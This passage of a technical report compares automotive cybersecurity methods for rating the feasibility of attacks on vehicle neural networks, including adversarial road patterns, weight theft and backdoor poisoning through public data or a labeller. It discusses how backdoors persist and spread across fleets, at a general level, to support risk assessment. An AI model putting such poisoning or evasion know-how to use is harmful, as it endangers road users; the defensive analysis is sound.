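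Checks on the labels can lower the CVSS score. If a second person reviews a random sample, the labeller can no longer expect to succeed every time, so attack complexity becomes high. The score falls from 2.84 to 1.62, or to 1.78 with a change of scope, and both results are rated low. In the attack-potential method, the same review might change the labeller's window of opportunity from easy to moderate, but the resulting sum of 18 would still be rated medium.

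*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes a risk method for machine learning that deals with insiders more directly. The analyst chooses one type of attacker and rates each condition for an attack from 0 to 1, including that attacker's ability to alter the training data. The method multiplies these values, so the poisoning risk is zero for an outsider who can't alter the data. The attack-potential method adds points, so a single factor can't rule out an attack in the same way. With a difficult window of opportunity and every other factor at its easiest level, the sum is 10 and the feasibility rating is high. *FRAME* tests its method on six systems, none of them a vehicle.

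The three cases compare as follows, with the scope unchanged for CVSS:

| Case | Attack potential, with waiting | Attack potential, work only | CVSS | Attack vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public data, sources unknown | 37, very low | 24, low | 2.22, medium | High |
| Public data, sources known | 24, low | 11, high | 2.22, medium | High |
| Staged scenes | 34, very low | 21, low | 1.05, very low | Low |
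| Labeller | 15, medium | 15, medium | 2.84, medium | High |

The three methods agree most closely on the staged-scene and labeller attacks. For public data with unknown sources, the attack vector and attack potential ratings contradict each other whether or not waiting time is counted. CVSS and attack potential would also contradict each other on an administrator's attack, which CVSS rates as harder (1.23) than planting images in unknown public sources (2.22) and attack potential would rate as much easier.

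### One network in every car

A sticker on a sign affects only the cars that pass it, but a poisoned network can affect every car that receives it. None of the three methods reflects this difference. The window of opportunity accounts for how many samples of a product the attacker needs, not how many the attack affects. CVSS records a change of scope, but the score is the same whether the attack affects one car or half a million.

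The impact rating doesn't account for the number of vehicles affected either. ISO/SAE 21434 describes security from the perspective of a single item, and a fatal collision already has the highest impact level, severe. For a severe impact, the example matrix assigns a risk value of 2 to the poisoning of unknown public sources and 5 to a known sticker attack. The manufacturer would deal with the sticker attack first, even if the poisoned network ended up in its entire fleet.

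Other risk methods do consider reach. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues, 2025) uses DREAD, which averages five scores, including one for affected users. The paper gives the poisoning of a decision model 4 for affected users, its highest score, and 3.8 overall. Tampering with the environment gets 1 and 2.8. But a separate score for reach is useful only if analysts agree on what they are scoring. The same list contains "machine learning tampering", a loosely defined threat that also involves altered data, with 2 for affected users and 2.4 overall.

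Breier and Hou leave an attack's reach out of the feasibility rating and record it as "leverage", so they require stronger evidence when an attack on one unit exposes others. They designed this rule for attacks on real hardware, but it also fits a network shared by a fleet. It would require a manufacturer to test its data checks with poisoned images before relying on a very low rating.

The number of cars is an upper limit on the harm, because a backdoor also needs its trigger to appear. A small coloured square may appear on one sign, while riders with yellow helmets may appear in many cities. *BadDreamer* also found that the backdoor was set off unintentionally by a rider in blue in 24.6 percent of cases and by a yellow bicycle in 31.4 percent. Such errors put more cars at risk, but also make the manufacturer more likely to notice the fault in testing.

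A backdoor can also remain usable after the original attacker is no longer involved. Anyone who learns the trigger can print it and stick it on a sign, an attack that scores 1 point, like the known pattern in the evasion cases. This later attack rates high, even if the original poisoning rated very low. The manufacturer can replace the network in all its cars with an update, but further training on clean data may not remove the backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, such training weakened a backdoor only slowly.

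## Which method separates easy attacks from hard ones

The table below lists the ratings of nine attacks, three from each class. A second rating appears in brackets where an engineer could defend it.

| Attack | Attack potential | CVSS | Attack vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known pattern beside the road | High | Low (medium) | Low (medium) |
| Pattern optimised on one model | Medium (high) | Very low (low) | Low (medium) |
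| Evasion of the intrusion detector | High (medium) | Very low | Very low |
| Copy through queries | High | Low | High |
| Weights read with a known glitch | High (medium) | Very low | Very low |
| Weights inferred from leakage | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| Altered images in public data | High (low) | Medium (low) | High |
| Staged scenes | Low (very low) | Very low (low) | Low (medium) |
| Labeller | Medium (high) | Medium (high) | High |

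The ratings assume that the attacker on the in-vehicle network installs a device in the car, that the copied service allows 10,000 queries a day with an ordinary account, and that the developer that collects public images has named its sources. For the three attacks through the camera, the main CVSS and attack-vector ratings are for local access, and the ones in brackets are for adjacent access. For public data and staged scenes, the main attack-potential rating covers only the attacker's work, and the one in brackets also includes the waiting time. The counts below are illustrative, are calculated from this table, and use the main ratings unless stated otherwise.

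### Levels, ties and correct order

Three counts show how well a method separates the nine attacks: how many of the four levels it uses, how many of the 36 pairs of attacks it rates the same (ties), and how many pairs it puts in the right order.

Attack potential uses all four levels and has 11 ties. CVSS uses three levels and has 12 ties, and attack vector uses three and has 9. Attack vector has the fewest because it puts exactly three attacks on each level it uses. A method that assigned levels at random could also have few ties, so the order in which a method ranks the attacks matters more than its number of ties.

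Ten of the 11 ties under attack potential are among the five attacks rated high. The original five-band scale, which Abouelnaga and Jakobs reproduce, splits the high band after 9 points. It would separate the two attacks with 11 points (copying through queries and public data) from the other three and reduce the ties from 11 to 5.

### A reference order built from outcomes

To check the order, one needs evidence of difficulty that doesn't come from the ratings. The best available evidence is what happened when somebody tried the attack:

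| Attack | Reported outcome | Reported time or cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known pattern | Misled two production cars on 97 percent of drives | 27 minutes of computing per picture, plus printing |
| Optimised pattern | Worked on research models, never tried with a production car's parameters | 27 to 63 minutes of computing |
| Evasion of the detector | Worked in a simulated car | None |
| Copy through queries | Worked on small research networks, no reported attempt on a carmaker's service | None for a sign recogniser |
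| Known glitch | Gave access to a Tesla computer, but nobody has shown that it yields the weights | €600 for tools and several months for the first attackers |
| Leakage | Failed on a 21-layer network even in a simulation without noise | More than $5,000 of computing |
| Public data | Backdoors worked when researchers altered the data themselves | None for planting the images |
| Staged scenes | Worked on a factory sensor system, no reported attempt on cars | None |
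| Labeller | None | None |

Here, one attack counts as easier than another if it worked on a more realistic target, or if it worked and the other failed, unless the reported time and cost suggest the opposite. An attack also counts as harder than another if it requires everything the other requires and more. All other pairs stay unordered, because an attack that nobody has tried is not necessarily hard.

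These rules order seven pairs of attacks. The known pattern is easier than the optimised pattern and the staged scenes, both of which include putting something up beside a road. It is also easier than evading the detector, using the glitch, or inferring the weights of a whole network from leakage. Evading the detector and using the glitch are each easier than inferring the weights.

There is not enough evidence to order the other 29 pairs of attacks. They include every pair involving copying through queries, the attack through public data or the attack through the labeller. An insider who changed labels successfully would have little reason to publish the result. The optimised pattern and the leakage attack can't be ordered against each other either, because the pattern worked only for attackers who already had the parameters, and getting those from a car may be the harder part.

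| Result for the seven ordered pairs | Attack potential | CVSS | Attack vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct order | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Tie | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Reversed order | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct order if points or scores replace levels | 7 | 5 | – |

Attack potential and CVSS separate easy attacks from hard ones equally well when compared by rating level, but they fail on different pairs of attacks. Attack potential rates the known pattern, the glitch and the evasion of the detector as high, so it doesn't show that the known pattern is easiest. CVSS rates the glitch, the evasion of the detector and the leakage attack as very low, so it doesn't show that the leakage attack is hardest. Comparing attack potential points instead of levels does separate the known pattern, which has 1 point, from the other two, which have 8. Comparing CVSS scores doesn't help, because all three physical attacks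 score 0.52.

This test is partly circular. Attack potential measures effort, and so does an order based partly on time and cost, so attack potential should do well. The rules reduce this problem because most of the ordered pairs depend on whether an attack worked and on what target, and two depend only on one attack including the steps of another. The result also doesn't favour attack potential on levels. Some circularity remains because the factor levels behind the ratings come from the same experiments. For example, the leakage attack scores 31 points because researchers failed to recover a whole network. A fair test would need analysts to rate the attacks before they know the outcomes.

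The sample is also small, and five of its seven pairs involve the known pattern. If that pattern failed on most cars, as older ones did in Wang and colleagues' road tests, little of the reference order would remain.

Besides ranking attacks in the right order, a method should give each one a rating that matches the effort it takes. Low should mean high effort, but CVSS and the attack vector method both give a low rating to a pattern that a layman can print and put up in an afternoon. They rate the glitch even lower, although students have used one to get into a production car's computer.

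### Fixing the attacker before rating

Attack potential's score of five correct pairs out of seven depends on the assumptions used. The score rises to seven if a stranger's parked car counts as a difficult window of opportunity and the glitch attacker still has to decode the format of the weights, because both attacks then rate medium. It falls to four if the optimised pattern's parameters count as public, because that pattern then rates high. CVSS stays at five and attack vector at three whether the camera counts as local or adjacent access.

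The choice of attacker has a larger effect. Suppose one engineer rates the known pattern for the expert who spent three months inventing it, while colleagues rate the glitch and the evasion of the detector for followers. The known pattern then gets 24 points and a low feasibility rating, so it appears harder than the glitch, the detector evasion and the optimised pattern. This reverses three pairs, ties one and leaves only three correct. The attack vector method also gets only three right, but it reverses none.

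Attack potential therefore separates the attacks best only if the company decides in advance whose effort to count. Rating everybody as a first attacker would be consistent but not very useful, because the Tesla glitch (27 points) and the leakage attack (31) would then both get a feasibility rating of very low. Fixing the knowledge level matters less in this sample, because counting information as confidential or public can create or remove a tie but doesn't reverse the order of any of the seven pairs.

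Breier and Hou ask engineers to declare the attackers when they define the item, before they rate anything. Their list has five profiles:

- the owner
- a workshop
- an unauthorised third party
- an analyst with a spare unit
- a remote attacker who can already run code in the car

It suits attacks on hardware, but an analysis of a neural network would also need to consider as attackers a person at the roadside, a customer of the query service, a contributor to public data and a labeller. If nobody has fully carried out an attack, such as inferring a whole network from leakage, the company still has to assume a first attacker.

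The rule for combining steps also needs to be specified. Suppose an attacker steals weights with a glitch (8 points) and uses them to design a pattern (11 points). Taking the highest level needed on each factor gives the path 15 points. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) uses only the hardest step, which gives 11 points and a high feasibility rating. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023) adds up the values of all the steps. That would give 19 points, the upper limit of the medium band, and would count the expert's skill and the equipment again at every step that needs them.

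### Why the methods contradict each other

For five of the nine attacks, at least two methods give ratings that are two or more levels apart. Attack potential and attack vector also rank seven pairs of attacks in opposite orders, and attack potential and CVSS do so for four pairs. CVSS and attack vector, which both start from the kind of access the attacker needs, never rank a pair in opposite orders. The contradictions have three main causes.

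**Physical access can be easy to get.** This explains the results for the glitch and the evasion of the intrusion detector, where the attack potential method gives a rating three levels above those of the other two methods. The contradictions remain under every reading in the table. Mairaj ud din and Ahmed cite documented thefts in which criminals reached the in-vehicle network through parts accessible from outside the car and sent messages on it with inexpensive devices. According to Breier and Hou, equipment costs from tens of US dollars for voltage glitches and from a few hundred for electromagnetic pulses.

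They also examined ten published attacks on vehicle components. Seven used a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update function, and only four involved an attack on a cryptographic calculation. Researchers who had the hardware often used access that the manufacturer had built for its own engineers. Annex 5 of UN Regulation No. 155 lists leftover debug ports among the threats that a manufacturer must consider. If a method always rates these threats very low, a manufacturer can easily meet that requirement without acting on them.

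**Network access can be hard to use.** For copying a model through queries, the CVSS and attack vector ratings are two levels apart because only CVSS includes the account and the thousands of queries as obstacles. The attack potential rating matches the attack vector rating at 10,000 queries a day but matches neither rating at 1,000. Remote entry into the in-vehicle network is another example of network access that is hard to use.

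The labeller already has an account, so network access is unusually easy for them to use. The attack vector rating reflects neither this advantage nor the outsider's difficulties.

Some kinds of access do not fit any attack vector category. The methods contradict each other on the two roadside patterns if engineers treat the camera as local access, but not if they treat it as adjacent. Agreement between the methods is therefore weak evidence of how hard it is to fool the car, because it depends on how the company interprets a definition written for computers.

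### What the choice does to risk values

In the standard's example risk matrix, which Unger and colleagues reproduce, the risk value for a severe impact ranges from 2 when attack feasibility is very low to 5 when it is high. If the stolen weights help to cause a severe collision, the known glitch therefore has a risk value of 5 under attack potential and 2 under both other methods.

Suppose all nine attacks lead to a severe impact and the manufacturer treats every risk with a value of 3 or more:

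| Method | Attacks with a value of 5 | Attacks with a value of 3 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack potential | Known pattern, evasion of the detector, copy through queries, glitch, public data | 8 of 9 |
| CVSS | None | 4 of 9 |
| Attack vector | Copy through queries, public data, labeller | 6 of 9 |

With attack vector, the most urgent attacks are all on servers and training data, so the manufacturer would restrict access to those systems first and leave the control unit's hardware until later. With CVSS, public data and the labeller come first with a value of 4, and five attacks fall below the threshold. With attack potential, only the leakage attack falls below it. That may be correct, but a list doesn't help much with a limited budget if nearly every attack on it needs treatment, so the manufacturer would again have to look at the points.

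The choice of method also affects the ratings of ordinary attacks. Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, compared their own method with the headlamp example in Annex H. In one scenario, an attacker gets into the navigation unit by Bluetooth and sends a false command that turns off the headlamps at night. The standard's example rates this attack as medium, which gives a risk value of 4. Marques and colleagues take scores for the attack's likelihood and the skill it requires from a public catalogue of attack patterns, add them together, and get a risk value of 3. In a second scenario, the attacker floods the network with messages, and both methods give a risk value of 2.

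They suggest that their lower value may be more realistic. This is hard to tell, because the catalogue's likelihood score covers more than the ease of the attack, and they don't test either value against an actual attack on a headlamp system.

### Assurance levels and PAS 8475

Even if a company rates feasibility by attack potential, following the Annex E example means using the attack vector, along with impact, to choose a cybersecurity assurance level (CAL), which sets how thoroughly engineers develop and test a component. Stealing weights with a glitch can therefore have a high feasibility rating and still lead to the lowest CAL available for its impact.

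Lightman (2025), in *Overview of PAS 8475*, explains that assurance levels should rest on stable factors instead of risk, which can change over time. Lightman co-chairs the group developing ISO/SAE PAS 8475, the companion document on assurance levels and targeted attack feasibility. Engineers assign a level during the concept phase and plan their work around it. If the level followed the feasibility rating, it could change whenever somebody published an attack. Using the attack vector avoids this, because the vector of a debug port, for example, stays the same.

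The attack vector is stable, but that alone doesn't make it a good criterion. Breier and Hou use impact and leverage to decide how much evidence a hardware attack needs. Whether all cars share the same model weights is also known early and seldom changes, and it indicates the possible damage better than the type of access does.

A low assurance level matters less when a component has several interfaces. Wooderson (2026) writes in *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* that engineers develop each component to the highest level among the requirements that apply to it. A camera computer with a cellular connection may get a high level because it can be attacked over the network, and that level also applies to its debug port. The debug port on a separate camera unit without a cellular connection may not get this benefit. Even on the connected computer, engineers can't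 tell from a high level that they should try a voltage glitch, but they could from Breier and Hou's test for hardware attacks.

The drafts of PAS 8475 keep impact and attack vector as the basis but reduce the four levels to three: basic, intermediate and advanced. Krzeszewski (2024), in *Updates on Activities in PWI 8475 CAL/TAF PAS, & PWI 8477 V&V*, adds that companies may include other stable factors if they justify them, such as accessibility, exposure, the operating environment and how well a component is separated from others. A company could use this option to raise the level of a camera that anybody at the roadside can show a pattern to, or of a control unit that is easy to buy second-hand, but only if it has already noticed the problem.

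The assurance level also affects who checks the work. Wooderson presents a proposal that would require no separate cybersecurity assessment at the lowest level. At the middle level, the assessor would have to come from outside the team and report to a different superior. At the highest level, the assessor would also have to be independent of the department's management, resources and release decisions. Under this proposal, a component assigned the lowest level because its attacks are assumed to be physical could reach production without an independent assessor questioning that assumption. Krzeszewski lists the TARA among the activities to which assurance levels do not apply, so raising the level would not make the TARA more thorough.

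Wooderson's examples of verification activities from the draft include penetration tests, fuzz tests and code analysis. None is specific to trained models, so a manufacturer would have to add its own tests with adversarial patterns or poisoned images.

Krzeszewski gives three targets for targeted attack feasibility (TAF), the other part of PAS 8475. TAF 1 means medium feasibility, TAF 2 low and TAF 3 very low. In an example by Lightman, a customer asks a supplier to reach TAF 1 on a component's communication path. The customer doesn't have to reveal the whole system's architecture, and the supplier can choose the protective measures.

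A TAF target works only if the carmaker and supplier use the same rating method. Suppose the carmaker asks for TAF 3 against the theft of weights. Under attack vector or CVSS, even theft through an open debug port gets a very low feasibility rating, so the supplier meets the target without doing anything. Under attack potential, the easiest remaining theft must score at least 25 points. An attack that takes an expert (6) more than six months (19) would score exactly 25.

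When both companies rate attacks through the camera by attack vector, the result depends on whether they classify the access as local or adjacent. If the carmaker asks for TAF 2 and they classify it as local, the unprotected camera already meets the target. If they classify it as adjacent, the rating is medium, and no improvement to the neural network can lower it. A contract with a TAF target therefore has to specify the rating method, the attacker and, if the method uses an attack vector, how to classify it.

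It should also say what counts as proof. Breier and Hou treat a TAF as a target for resistance, and their own levels determine whether a supplier can show through documentation that it has reached the target or must show it by testing. Wooderson expects TAF to appear in an informative annex, so companies would have to agree among themselves on what counts as proof.

### Different values, early design and combined methods

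Annex G only gives examples, so a company may decide that physical access means medium feasibility, or give it a larger weight in CVSS. That would correct some ratings that are too low, but it wouldn't separate the known glitch from the leakage attack. Both have the same attack vector and the same values for all four CVSS metrics, so any table or set of weights gives them the same rating.

The weaknesses of attack potential are easier to correct by changing the values. A company can divide the high band or replace the jump after one month with smaller steps. It would then have to tell its customers, because a medium rating would no longer mean the same as it did under the original values.

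Another argument is that coarse methods suit early design. Before engineers have trained a network, they can't know how long an attacker needs to fool it, but they may already know that the vehicle will have a camera and a cellular connection. *Implementation of Automotive Cybersecurity Assurance Level* (2026) determines assurance levels from attack vectors and severity in the concept phase. The attack-vector method is reasonable for listing points of entry at this stage.

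The attack-vector method is less suitable for deciding which attacks to drop. An early filter should err toward rating attacks too high, because engineers can correct an overestimate later but may never return to an attack they have excluded. Compared with attack potential, the attack-vector method rates four of the nine attacks lower and only one higher, while CVSS rates seven lower and none higher. Breier and Hou offer an alternative for hardware that also works early. Until test results are available, engineers use the points of a follower who attacks an unprotected component. No comparable published reference values exist for roadside patterns or poisoning.

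A company could also combine the methods. Marques and colleagues describe the headlamp example as drawing on both attack vector and attack potential. Taking the highest of the three ratings would be cautious, but it would require two extra ratings for each attack and change only one of the nine attack-potential ratings, raising the labeller's from medium to high.

Using different methods for different attacks makes more sense. Breier and Hou recommend that companies which normally use attack vector or CVSS rate the more consequential hardware attacks by attack potential. The same exception would suit attacks through cameras. The resulting ratings are not fully comparable, since a medium rating would describe distance for a Bluetooth attack but effort for a pattern. The company also has to decide in advance which attacks get which method, so that an engineer can't choose whichever gives the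 more convenient result.

### FRAME, a method made for machine learning attacks

FRAME, a method from outside Annex G, is a candidate because Shapira and colleagues designed it for evasion, extraction and poisoning, including attacks in the physical world. It avoids two of the problems described above.

First, it has the system's owner fill in a questionnaire for one particular attacker, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider. The questions cover the model and its data, the conditions for an attack and the harm it could do. One asks how easily this attacker can manipulate the model's inputs digitally. A language model rewrites the questions to fit the system, so the owner needs technical knowledge of the system but no expertise in attacks on machine learning.

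Second, FRAME takes success rates into account. Its developers collected results from published experiments and the conditions under which each attack worked. The program selects the results that best match the system, combines them with the questionnaire answers and ranks the attacks by risk. Annex G has no comparable step.

However, road tests by Wang and colleagues showed that published success rates can be misleading. FRAME would need results from production cars to avoid being misled, and there are still very few.

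Shapira and colleagues report that their results agreed closely with those of experts on six systems. This is useful evidence that people without special training can produce a ranking similar to an expert's. It doesn't show that the experts were right, because the results were compared with the experts' analysis, not with attempted attacks.

A carmaker would also have to fit FRAME into its TARA. FRAME's risk score for each attack already includes the impact, whereas the standard requires a separate feasibility rating on four levels. The carmaker would have to extract the feasibility part of the score, set thresholds for the four levels and justify them to an assessor. It might be simpler to keep attack potential and borrow two ideas from FRAME: a separate rating for each type of attacker, and a record of how often the attack has worked on comparable systems.
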